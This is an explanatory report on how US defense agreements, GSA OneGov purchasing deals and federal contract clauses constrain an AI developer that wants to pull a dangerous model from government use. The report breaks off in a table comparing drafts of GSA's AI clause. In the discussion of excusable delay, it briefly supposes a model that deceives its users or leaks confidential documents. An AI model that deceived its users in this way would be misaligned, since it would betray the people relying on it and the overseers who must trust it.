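# Government and defense AI contracts as obstacles to rapid model withdrawal

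## What did the US government buy, and what would withdrawing a model from it mean?

In a safety-driven withdrawal, a developer removes or restricts an AI model it has already released because it judges the model's risks too high. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Since the summer of 2025, the US government has bought all four for soldiers, intelligence analysts and civil servants, partly through defense agreements with the developers and partly through purchasing deals open to every federal agency. A developer that withdrew one of these models would take a tool away from the government, and would often have to go through another company to do so.

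A withdrawal can take several forms, and they differ in how much the user loses:

- Full removal: the developer stops running the model for everyone, and requests to it fail or go to a different model.
- Limits on who may use it: the model keeps running, but only for customers whom the developer has vetted, or for everyone outside a particular group.
- Disabling some functions: the model stays available without, say, the ability to run code, or with a filter that blocks requests on a subject such as pathogens.
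- Return to an older version: the developer replaces the current model with its predecessor, whose faults it already knows.

Developers have reasons to act after a model's release because testing beforehand covers only a small part of what millions of users will try. Months later, someone may discover a way around the safeguards, a criminal use or a dangerous ability. A model may also behave differently once it works with real tools and accounts.

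An office that uses a chatbot to summarise regulations would hardly notice a return to an earlier version, but a military cyber unit would notice immediately if the developer blocked help with hacking, one of the abilities a worried developer would restrict first. Some government users also have their own models. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models specially for national security customers, and OpenAI offers custom national security models on a limited basis. A developer that pulled its public model would therefore have to decide separately what to do about the government version, which might well have the same fault.

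### The four defense agreements of 2025

The largest headline sums came from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. On 16 June 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, created in 2022 to merge the department's separate AI efforts, signed an agreement with OpenAI to build prototypes for administrative work and frontline operations. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), an official of the office said the work would include "agentic workflows", meaning software that carries out a chain of tasks with little human help.

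On 14 July the office announced equal awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies* reproduced the announcement, which described a "commercial-first approach" in which the department would adapt existing models, where it might once have paid for a military system built from scratch. This approach is attractive to the government because private investors had already paid for the models and the department could compare four suppliers at once.

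Each of the four awards has a $200 million ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under the agreement but not a promise to spend that much. The government is bound by the obligation, the money it has legally committed to the supplier. OpenAI's obligation at signing was $1,999,998, about one percent of the ceiling. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reported that the four awards would reach their combined $800 million only if the office exercised every option.

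OpenAI's agreement looks much like other big Pentagon technology contracts, which spread a huge headline figure over many years and guarantee little of it. Breaking Defense had distinguished it from those contracts because the work was due to finish by July 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's entry for the agreement, shows that total obligations were still about $2.0 million when the record last changed, on 31 March 2026. By then the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the award's potential value had risen by one dollar. The entry covers only this agreement, however, and the department may well pay for OpenAI's models by other routes.

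OpenAI was claiming $10 billion in annual recurring revenue in June 2025, so even the full ceiling of its agreement came to two percent of a year's sales. A company that size would not keep a dangerous model running to save $2 million, but it might hesitate to lose the later business that a good record with the Pentagon would bring.

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of defense contract that is exempt from most federal procurement rules and that the Pentagon uses to attract firms with little history of government work. Anthropic described a two-year term in which it would work with the Pentagon to find uses for its models, build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on defense data, help to anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchange performance data and feedback from operations. The Pentagon pays the money it has obligated and supplies the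 data and access. It need not buy anything afterwards, but if a competitively awarded prototype succeeds, US law allows it to award a production contract without a new competition.

Anthropic's public description contains no promise to keep a given version of Claude running for two years. Google's is even looser. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Jim Kelly (2025), who runs Google's federal business, wrote that the department "may deploy" the company's models and cloud services. The agreements themselves could contain firmer duties than the announcements, and other transaction agreements give the two sides considerable room to set their own terms.

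The suppliers attached conditions of use. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use had to comply with the company's policies, which at the time prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon openly disputed conditions of this kind in early 2026.

### The Schedule and the OneGov deals

Civilian agencies bought the same models in a different way. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, keeps a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts called the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA (2025) announced on 5 August 2025 that it had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. An agency still has to place an order to buy a listed model. Under GSA's *OneGov IT* guidance, the usual steps apply even to discounted offers, including getting quotes from suppliers and keeping a written record of the choice.

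The discounts came through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates one price for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced the ChatGPT offer on 6 August, giving each agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reported that, according to GSA, the previous Schedule price was $191 per user per year, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users. GSA (2025) announced an offer for Claude, covering all three branches of government, on 12 August, and GSA (2025) announced one for Gemini on 21 August. GSA (2025) announced the Grok agreement on 25 September and called its 18-month term the longest of any OneGov AI agreement up to then.

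| Product | First OneGov offer | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for one year, from August 2025 | 50% off usage prices until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency for up to one year, from August 2025 | 40% off usage prices until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency, from August 2025 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months, from September 2025 | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

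The terms in the right-hand column come from GSA's *Buy SI* list, updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Some later notices give the $1 price as per user, but GSA's spokesperson said explicitly in 2025 that a single dollar covered everyone in the agency.

Some of the 2025 offers were extended past their original end dates. Claude's was due to end on 10 August 2026, according to a purchasing guide from Carahsoft, which resold it. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported that the date moved to 30 September and then to 31 October. Google's offer has been extended twice, the second time to 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

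OpenAI and Anthropic have switched to charging by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The OpenAI deal runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with no minimum order, platform fee or spending commitment. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said in the agency's announcement that the first deals had let agencies try the tools before committing to a long acquisition, and that consumption pricing was the next step now that agencies were building AI into their regular operations. Anthropic's replacement deal, announced on 27 October, also sets no minimum purchase and covers state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

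Pay-as-you-go terms simplify a withdrawal in one respect, because an agency that loses a model has no prepaid subscription to recover. But Stanton's reason for the change implies that more agencies now use these models for routine work than did in 2025. FedScoop quoted Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, on what happens when a promotional price ends. She said the main burden of switching is the disruption of "unwinding months of institutional dependency", more than the price of another licence. An agency knows in advance when a discount will end, but it may not have the same notice of a withdrawal.

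A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access to them, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. The figures for actual use come from the suppliers. OpenAI claimed over a million users across federal, state and local government, and Anthropic said in October that weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February, so Anthropic's starting point may have been unusually low.

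The agencies also mostly bought a changing service, not a fixed piece of software. GSA's release on Claude promised "continuous updates as new capabilities are released". An agency that buys on those terms has accepted that the model behind the name will change, usually to a newer one. If Anthropic replaced a faulty version with an older one, the agency would still have Claude, but if Anthropic removed the model with no substitute, the agency would be without the product it had ordered. The Grok offer is a partial exception, because GSA named the included models, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast.

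### Indirect routes

Developers often sell to the government through resellers. The $1 Claude offer, for example, was available only through the Schedule contract of Carahsoft, a technology reseller in Virginia. GSA has said that it deliberately ran many of the early OneGov offers through resellers as a transition, and that it plans to move them to direct contracts with the manufacturers over time.

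For example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, began a $1 pilot of Claude for Government on 23 February 2026, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*. The FCC cancelled the pilot on 11 March, after the president's order, and signed a new 85-day pilot order on 8 July. The new order was between the FCC and Carahsoft, and Anthropic supplied the product but did not sign.

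An agency can also depend on a model it never ordered. GSA's guidance allows an agency to authorize its contractors to order through OneGov in support of a government contract, so a consulting firm might use Claude or ChatGPT on the agency's behalf. Perplexity, an AI search company with a OneGov deal at $0.25 per agency, offers a product that runs on several leading models. In both cases, the agency could lose a function if a model were withdrawn.

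Agencies can also get models through cloud platforms. Before a federal agency may use a cloud service, the service generally has to pass a security assessment under the federal program FedRAMP, which takes time. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had avoided the wait by offering their models through Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Claude for Government now has its own FedRAMP authorization at the High level, but agencies can still use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI. Some Claude models on Bedrock are also authorized for defense data at impact levels 4 and 5, two of the levels the Defense Department uses to rank the sensitivity of the data a cloud service may store.

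Integrators build the model into a larger system. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defense customers, has built Claude into software used on classified networks, where Anthropic says defense and intelligence organizations use it to analyse large amounts of data. Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. Poulson wrote that Claude was among the models in Maven during the US strikes on Iran that began in late February 2026, which reportedly numbered more than 2,000 in 96 hours. A developer that removed a model from such a system on safety grounds would have to consider what the people relying on it were doing at the time.

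Shared portals put several companies' models behind one login. GSA built a chatbot for its own staff in March 2025 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then developed the idea into USAi, a platform for other agencies. GSA's AI chief said that GSA would stay responsible for the infrastructure if other agencies joined. USAi was free at first and now charges a platform fee plus the cost of use.

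The Defense Department has several equivalents. The Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which runs on software from the company Ask Sage, gives combatant commands and the Joint Staff a choice of commercial models. Others are embedded in Maven and in Advana, the department's data-analysis platform. In December 2025 the department also opened GenAI.mil, a portal for its personnel, with Gemini as the first model. A portal makes losing one model less disruptive, because users can switch to another on the same menu if it can do the job.

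### Classified work in 2026

The 2025 agreements were for prototypes, and OpenAI's government business was then largely unclassified. By March 2026, the company had a Pentagon contract to provide models for classified operations, with AWS as a partner, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. OpenAI had earlier revised its agreement with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through rival clouds. Fully withdrawing an OpenAI model from government could therefore now require action by Microsoft and AWS as well as OpenAI, and for classified systems, by people with the clearance to work on them.

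On 27 February 2026, Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). By then, other parts of the government had become open to working with Anthropic again, and Poulson dates the return of its status as a federal contractor to 12 June.

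He also relays a Financial Times report from early June that the National Security Agency, the signals-intelligence agency, had begun to use Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber operations. About half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the agency to guide its use and customize models. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so this use is odd given the designation. It is also rare for a developer to have its own staff working alongside the user, and such a developer could presumably learn of a problem and act on it faster than one that sells through a reseller.

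Google's position differs from both because it owns the cloud as well as the model. Its Distributed Cloud, a version of its infrastructure that customers can install on their own premises, was authorized for top secret data by July 2025. The air-gapped appliance, a unit that runs without an internet connection, had recently reached impact level 6, which covers secret data. Google cannot remotely remove a model from a disconnected machine, so someone would have to go to the machine or the customer would have to agree to remove the model.

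### Who could switch a model off

The company that holds the contract is therefore often not the one that runs the computers. The customer can also shut off access itself. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that after the February order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff that it was "disabling enterprise Claude" and would preserve their chat histories, and GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Schedule. These removals needed no action from Anthropic. In a safety-driven withdrawal, the developer acts first, and how much it can do alone depends on the channel through which the government gets the model.

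The last column of the table follows from who operates the equipment. A contract may forbid a company to do what its equipment allows.

| Channel | Who holds the government contract | Who hosts the model | Who could physically switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale, such as ChatGPT under the 2026 OneGov deal | OpenAI | OpenAI, on its own service | OpenAI; the agency can close its own accounts |
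| Reseller, such as the FCC's Claude order | Carahsoft | Anthropic, on its own service | Anthropic; the FCC can stop using it |
| Cloud platform, such as Claude on Bedrock | Amazon or a reseller | Amazon | Amazon; Anthropic as far as its terms with Amazon allow |
| Gemini in Google's cloud | Google or a reseller | Google | Google |
| Google's air-gapped appliance | Google or a reseller | The customer, on its own site | The customer; Google only with physical access |
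| Integrator, such as Claude in Palantir's classified software | Palantir | A cloud provider or the government, on a classified network | Palantir, the host or the government; Anthropic only with access to the network |
| USAi | GSA runs the portal and buys from the suppliers | The developers or their cloud providers | GSA for the portal's users; the host for everyone |
| GenAI.mil | The developer or a reseller, with the Defense Department running the portal | The developer or a cloud provider | The Defense Department for the portal's users; the host for everyone |

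## Can a government contractor lawfully stop supplying a model?

A developer may break a contract by switching off a model. Under the government's standard terms for commercial purchases, an agency can stop buying at any time, but the contractor must keep supplying until the contract ends or both sides agree otherwise. The only general excuse for stopping is an event outside the contractor's control. A developer that withdraws a model because it now thinks the model is dangerous is acting on its own judgement, so its legal position depends heavily on what the contract already allowed.

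### Which rules apply in late 2026

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases, is undergoing its first comprehensive revision since 1984. President Trump ordered the rewrite in April 2025, and agencies adopted the new text through "deviations", temporary departures from the published rules, before formal rulemaking began. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first batch of formal proposals in June. A second batch on 18 September included Part 12, which covers commercial products and services, with comments due by 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The proposals gave no date for final rules, and on 9 November an OMB official described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing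 Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, already use the new text. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* has required the Pentagon's officers to use it since 1 February 2026. The Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026) gives the model wording in full, dated November 2025. A contract keeps the version it was signed with unless the parties modify it, so many agreements from 2025 still have the older clauses. Often only the lettering differs. In FAR 52.212-4, the clause that matters most here, the disputes paragraph has moved from (d) to (e).

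### The government can leave and the contractor cannot

FAR 52.212-4 sets the terms for nearly every federal purchase of commercial products and services. Under paragraph (l), the government may end all or part of the contract "for its sole convenience", and the contractor must stop work immediately. The government then pays the share of the price that matches the work done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination, but not costs the contractor could have avoided. The clause gives the contractor no equivalent right to end the contract.

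The government can also use this right to press for new terms. Agencies had to try to add FAR 52.222-90, a clause on diversity programmes, to existing contracts by 24 July 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explained that if a contractor declined, the contracting officer could consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs, and might end it for convenience. A developer that wanted to add a safety term mid-contract would not have this leverage, because paragraph (d) requires both sides to agree in writing to any change of terms.

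A contractor has some lawful ways to stop supplying a model. Under the simplified procedures that agencies use for commercial purchases of up to $9 million, a purchase order is an offer that becomes binding under FAR 12.201-1 once the supplier accepts it in writing or performs a substantial part of it. A developer that finds a fault can therefore turn down orders it has not yet accepted. It can also let an existing order expire, or show the agency its evidence and ask for permission to remove the model. The agency would often have good reason to agree, since its own staff and data would be exposed to the fault.

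If the agency refuses, paragraph (e) requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until final resolution of any dispute arising under the contract. The standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, also requires the contractor to comply with the contracting officer's decisions in the meantime. Under the Contract Disputes Act, that officer has 60 days to decide a claim, or longer for a large one if the officer names a date. The contractor then has 90 days to appeal to a contract appeals board, or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A developer that followed this route would keep a model running for months during a dispute over whether it was too dangerous to run.

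Courts have recognised an exception for serious breaches by the government. In *Northern Helex v. United States* (1972), the Court of Claims accepted that a helium producer could stop deliveries after the government stopped paying. That precedent does little to help a developer whose customer has paid its bills and followed the rules.

The duty to continue has a sound purpose. If suppliers could cut off service whenever they disagreed with a customer, they could use the threat to win arguments about price or policy, and the public would lose services during the dispute. The duty sends the dispute to a court or board instead. It works less well for a dangerous model because it assumes that continued supply does no harm in the meantime. That is usually true of word processors and office furniture, but a model that helps attackers write malware could cause harm before the contracting officer's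 60 days had passed.

### GSA's "continued performance" paragraph

Purchases through GSA's Schedule come with a stricter version of the same clause. GSA's senior procurement executive set out the current wording in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). The wording dates from July 2026, and GSA's contracting staff had to start using it by 19 October. Paragraph (v)(1)(iv) of GSAR 552.212-4, headed "Continued performance", bars a supplier from acting to "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights granted to the Government", except as the contract allows. A supplier that believes the agency has broken the agreement must bring a legal claim and keep performing.

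Software companies sell on standard terms that commonly let them suspend an account or retire a product. When the customer is a federal agency, paragraph (v) automatically becomes part of those terms and overrides anything that conflicts with it. A clause in a developer's online terms allowing it to suspend any user at any time would therefore lose much of its force against an agency that bought through GSA.

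The January 2023 version in GSA's *Part 552* had the same rule in substance at (w)(1)(iv), so older Schedule orders are subject to it as well. The main change in wording is that the old text covered a "supplier or licensor" and the new one covers only a "supplier", which could matter for sales through resellers. In the $1 Claude offer, which Carahsoft sold, Anthropic was plainly a licensor. It may well count as a supplier too, because the paragraph governs the terms that a vendor offers to the public, and those were Anthropic's. But a developer can now argue that it is only a licensor and so is not covered, which it could not argue under the 2023 text.

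The exception for what "this contract" allows is harder to interpret. Paragraph (v)(1)(i) makes the supplier's terms part of the contract, so a developer could argue that the contract allows it to suspend a dangerous model if those terms do. The government could answer that this reading would leave the rule with almost no effect, since any supplier could escape it by reserving a right to suspend in its standard terms. It could also point to paragraph (v)(2), under which GSA's language prevails if it conflicts with the supplier's. The government seems to have the better argument, at least against a general right to suspend for any reason. A narrow right, limited to serious safety risks and visible to the agency when it signed, would be easier to defend.

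Where such a right appears in the contract would also matter. When parts of a GSA contract conflict, paragraph (r) gives first priority to the schedule of supplies and services, which describes what the agency is buying. Paragraph (v) is in the group that ranks second, and the supplier's own terms rank third. A developer that wanted a dependable right to withdraw a model would therefore do best to put it in the description of the service, for example by offering access to a family of models that the developer may restrict on stated safety grounds.

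A developer that wants a safety exception would have to include it in its terms before the award. Under paragraph (v)(1)(vi), a supplier may update its terms afterwards only if the change is not material, and material changes include any that reduce the overall level of service or alter the government's rights. If a developer added a safety exception to its website in response to an incident, it could not enforce the exception against an agency that had already signed unless the agency agreed to modify the contract.

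### Would a safety reason excuse the developer?

A contractor that stops supplying a model would most naturally look for an excuse in paragraph (f) of FAR 52.212-4, which covers excusable delays. Under that paragraph, a contractor is not liable for failing to perform if the cause was beyond its reasonable control and it was not at fault or negligent. Its examples include fires, floods, epidemics, strikes and acts of a public enemy. A developer's decision to withdraw its own model looks quite unlike any of these. The developer would have to argue that the model's danger, rather than the decision to withdraw it, caused the failure to perform.

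This argument would be strongest after an outside attack. Suppose a foreign intelligence service found a way to take over a model that agencies were using, and the developer suspended it for three days to build a defense. The attack was beyond the developer's control, the suspension was a direct response, and the developer restored service. The argument would be weaker if the developer's own researchers found that the model deceived its users. The developer had trained the model and chosen how much to test it, so the government could argue that the developer was at fault. Developers also state in their safety policies that they may withdraw a model, which makes it harder to claim that they could not have planned for a withdrawal.

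A contractor that relies on paragraph (f) must tell the contracting officer in writing as soon as possible, remedy the delay quickly, and report when the problem has ended. These duties suit a temporary suspension better than a permanent removal.

The developer could instead argue that it had only changed its product, and FAR 12.107 helps with that argument. It directs agencies to buy commercial software under the licences that companies customarily offer the public, if those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs, and to take only the rights in the licence. If the ordinary licence lets the developer replace one model with another, the government has usually bought a product that may change. However, FAR 12.107 refers to software, and a model that runs on the developer's computers may count as a service. GSA's paragraph would still apply to a Schedule purchase.

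The product description then matters, because an order that names Grok 4 leaves less room for a substitute than one for ChatGPT Enterprise. GSA's clause on large language models separately requires notice of model changes. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new solicitations from 19 October 2026.

The developer could also rely on the contract's quality terms. Under paragraph (o), the contractor warrants that what it delivers is fit for the purpose described in the contract, and under paragraph (b) it may offer only items that conform to the contract. A developer that knows its model leaks confidential documents could reasonably argue that continuing to supply it would be a breach. But the usual remedy for a faulty service is to repair or replace it, so this argument supports moving quickly to a safer model better than it supports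 withdrawing the model without a replacement.

The table shows how these rules apply to the kinds of withdrawal a developer might choose when a Schedule order has no special safety term.

| What the developer does | Likely position under the contract |
|---|---|
| Returns the agency to an older version | Usually allowed if the order names the service and not the version; the agency may seek a lower price if the older model cannot do the work described |
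| Blocks one function, such as help with hacking | Allowed if the order does not promise that function; otherwise a faulty service that the developer must fix or discount |
| Restricts the model to vetted customers | No breach if the agency stays on the list; a suspension of its rights if it does not |
| Removes the model and offers a different one | Safest with the agency's written agreement; otherwise depends on how similar the two are |
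| Removes the model with no replacement | Probably default, unless an outside event excuses it |

### When an official body orders the withdrawal

A developer is in a much better position if the government tells it to stop. Paragraph (f) lists acts of the government in its "sovereign or contractual capacity" among the events that may excuse a contractor. If a federal regulator banned a model, another agency could not easily treat the developer as in default for obeying. The excuse protects the developer from liability but does not entitle it to payment for service it did not provide.

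If the order came from the customer, the contract would normally end under paragraph (l), and the contractor could claim its termination charges. Neither rule clearly covers an informal request. A developer that removed a model because an official phoned to express concern would still have acted voluntarily, and would be wise to ask for a written instruction first. A regulator's order that stopped public access but allowed government use would not excuse the developer for cutting off an agency.

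A contractor may still have to show an absence of fault when an official order prevents delivery. In *General Injectables & Supplies v. Gates* (2008), a distributor had failed to deliver flu vaccine to the Defense Department after British regulators suspended the manufacturer's licence. On appeal, the Federal Circuit rejected the distributor's excuse under the same paragraph of FAR 52.212-4, because the distributor had not shown that the manufacturer was not at fault. A reseller of AI models could be in a similar position. If a regulator banned a model because the developer had tested it carelessly, the reseller might be liable under its government contract for the developer's mistakes.

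The case also involved a foreign regulator, and AI developers are subject to several. An order from the European Commission would not be an act of "the Government", which in the FAR means the United States. It could still qualify as an event beyond the contractor's control, since the events listed in paragraph (f) are only examples. But the developer would have to explain why an order about the European market required it to switch off a model in Washington.

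### What default costs

If no excuse applies, the government may terminate the contract for cause under paragraph (m). It can do so for any default, for breach of any term, or for failure to give "adequate assurances of future performance" when asked. A developer that had just withdrawn one model might struggle to give such assurances about the next, because it would have to admit that it might withdraw that one too.

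The contracting officer must normally send a cure notice first, which gives the contractor a chance to fix the problem. Neither the clause nor FAR 12.304 sets a deadline for the fix. A developer could use the time to offer a different model, which would probably resolve many cases. If the government terminates and a court or board later finds the termination improper, it counts as a termination for convenience, and the contractor receives the payments described above.

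After a valid termination for cause, the government owes nothing for services it has not accepted, and the contractor is liable for any remedies the law provides. The usual remedy is the cost of repurchase, the extra amount the agency must pay another supplier for something similar. Before the rewrite, FAR 12.403 named this as the government's preferred remedy. The new FAR 12.304 states no preference and has the contracting officer tell the contractor which remedies the government will seek, or when it will decide. Paragraph (p) shields contractors from liability for the wider consequences of defects in items the government has accepted, such as the cost of a bad decision based on a faulty summary. Its protection is less clear for a contractor that has stopped supplying altogether.

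Little money may be at stake in a $1 OneGov order. Suppose an agency with 1,000 users paid $1 for a year of a chatbot, and the developer withdrew it after six months with no substitute. The unused half of the order would be worth 50 cents. If the agency could move to Gemini at $0.47, it would have no extra cost to claim beyond the trouble of switching.

The bill would be larger if no rival were selling at a token price. At $191 per user per year, which GSA gave as the earlier price of ChatGPT Enterprise, six months for 1,000 people would cost $95,500. The low price of the original order does not protect the developer, because repurchase costs are the difference between the old price and the new one. But $95,500 would be trivial for any of the four developers. The government also has to act reasonably, so it cannot buy an extravagant replacement at the developer's expense.

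The damage to the developer's reputation could cost far more. Under FAR 12.304, the contracting officer must report a termination for cause to the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System, a database that officials consult before making awards. FAR 12.203 calls past performance an important factor in choosing suppliers. It also lets officials consider a company's record as a subcontractor, so a developer that sold through a reseller could not rely on the reseller's name to hide its role in a termination. The developer's next contract might be worth millions of dollars, and a competitor for it could remind the agency of the termination.

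The most severe consequence is debarment, which excludes a company from new contracts across the executive branch, generally for up to three years. FAR 9.406-2 allows it for a wilful failure to perform, among other causes, and a safety-driven withdrawal is deliberate. GSA's staff must refer serious performance deficiencies to the official who decides on debarment, and under Koses's text, deficiencies affecting more than one contract may warrant consideration. A developer that withdrew a model from every customer at once would immediately have deficiencies of that kind.

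Debarment would still be an unlikely response to a well-explained withdrawal. The company has 30 days to respond to a proposed debarment and may present its case in person. Debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish the contractor, so a company that withdrew a model to prevent harm could argue that doing so showed it to be responsible. GSA's referral must also explain how debarment would affect GSA's own programmes. If agencies relied on the developer's other models, that explanation might be enough to stop the debarment.

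### Other transaction agreements

FAR 52.212-4 does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Contract Disputes Act generally does not either. The parties decide whether the developer may leave early, how much notice it must give, and whether it must keep working during a dispute. A developer with enough bargaining power could obtain a right to withdraw a model for safety reasons, which the standard commercial terms lack. It could also agree to terms that are stricter for the developer than the FAR's.

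The government has not published the exit terms of these agreements, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. Some older defense templates are more even-handed than the FAR. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has used sample agreements that let either side end the work, after consulting the other, if it reasonably decides that the results will not justify the cost. That wording was meant for unsuccessful research. A developer could try to apply it to a model that had become too dangerous, but would be better off with a term that mentioned safety.

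The freedom to negotiate may not last beyond the prototype. The production award can be another agreement of the same kind or an ordinary procurement contract. If the Pentagon chose a procurement contract for a commercial model, the rules on disputes, excusable delay and termination in FAR 52.212-4 would normally apply. A developer that had secured a right to stop supplying the prototype for safety reasons would have to ask for it again, when more people in the department were using the model.

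When the Pentagon gets a model through an integrator such as Palantir, the exit terms depend on two agreements, one between the Pentagon and the integrator and one between the integrator and the developer. The developer might be free to stop supplying Palantir while Palantir still owes the Pentagon a working system.

### Could the government compel supply?

Under US law, a company that breaks a contract usually owes money, so a developer willing to accept the costs described above could still withdraw its model. The government could go further by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, as the Pentagon threatened to do against Anthropic in February 2026.

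Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and perform contracts that he considers necessary for national defense, and to put them ahead of other work. The Commerce Department runs the main system for doing this, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and has authorized the Defense Department to use it. An official places a "rated order", which carries one of two priority ratings and a delivery date. The supplier generally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, depending on the rating, and may reject it only on limited grounds. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order the supplier to comply.

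Rated orders are routine in defense purchasing, and the rewritten FAR 12.202 has a place for the rating in the standard notice for commercial purchases. Using one to keep a withdrawn AI model running would be unusual, but the government would start from a strong position, since the Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods and defines national defense broadly. A developer that had restricted its model to a few vetted customers would still be able to supply it, and officials could argue that they were only asking to be served first.

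Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, so a developer that had removed the model for everyone could say it no longer offered the model. A supplier may also refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". A developer could argue that its safety limits are among those terms, although the government might answer that the phrase means ordinary commercial conditions such as price and payment.

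The legal doubts grow if the government wants something the developer has never sold, such as a version of the model without its safeguards. Section 101 mainly lets the government decide whose order comes first, and it is much less clear that it lets officials dictate how a company designs its product. The government could point to March 2020, when President Trump invoked the act to have General Motors make ventilators, which it did not normally produce. But General Motors was already working on ventilators by then, and the main arguments were about price and speed, whereas an AI developer would be objecting to the product itself.

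A developer could also raise the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as expression. Forcing engineers to retrain a model to give answers they thought dangerous might therefore count as compelled speech. The argument is weaker when the government only wants access to an existing model, because that looks more like an ordinary sale of a service.

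A developer forced to keep a dangerous model running could also be sued for any harm it caused. Section 707 of the act protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order, but it does not require the government to reimburse their losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under orders backed by the act tried to recover what they had spent on settling veterans' lawsuits, and the Supreme Court ruled against them. The developer could use section 707 as a defense, but it would probably have to pay its own legal costs and any settlement.

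The act's main powers also expire unless Congress extends them, as it has done repeatedly, so a rated order is possible only while the latest extension is in force.

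## What does the General Services Administration's AI clause require when a model is changed or removed?

Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had a contract clause specifically for large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. It normally requires a contractor that wants to replace a model to give the government 30 calendar days' written notice. A developer that has just found a dangerous fault may be unwilling to wait that long, so the clause's emergency rules matter a great deal. The clause also leaves in place the older duty to keep supplying, so a developer could give proper notice of a withdrawal and still break its contract.

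### Three versions

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. In its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it was collecting comments before taking any further step because the issue was complex. It received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking.

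The March column in the table follows GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June column draws on FedScoop and analyses by lawyers who advise contractors: Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), PilieroMazza (2026), Parker Poe (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop describe the final terms.

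| Subject | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final clause of 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of planned changes to the AI systems the contractor has disclosed; 7 days to report a change that weakens safeguards or performance | 30 days' notice of a material change | 30 calendar days' notice of a material change; 5 business days to pass on a provider's retirement notice; 7 calendar days to report weaker safeguards or performance; separate emergency rules |
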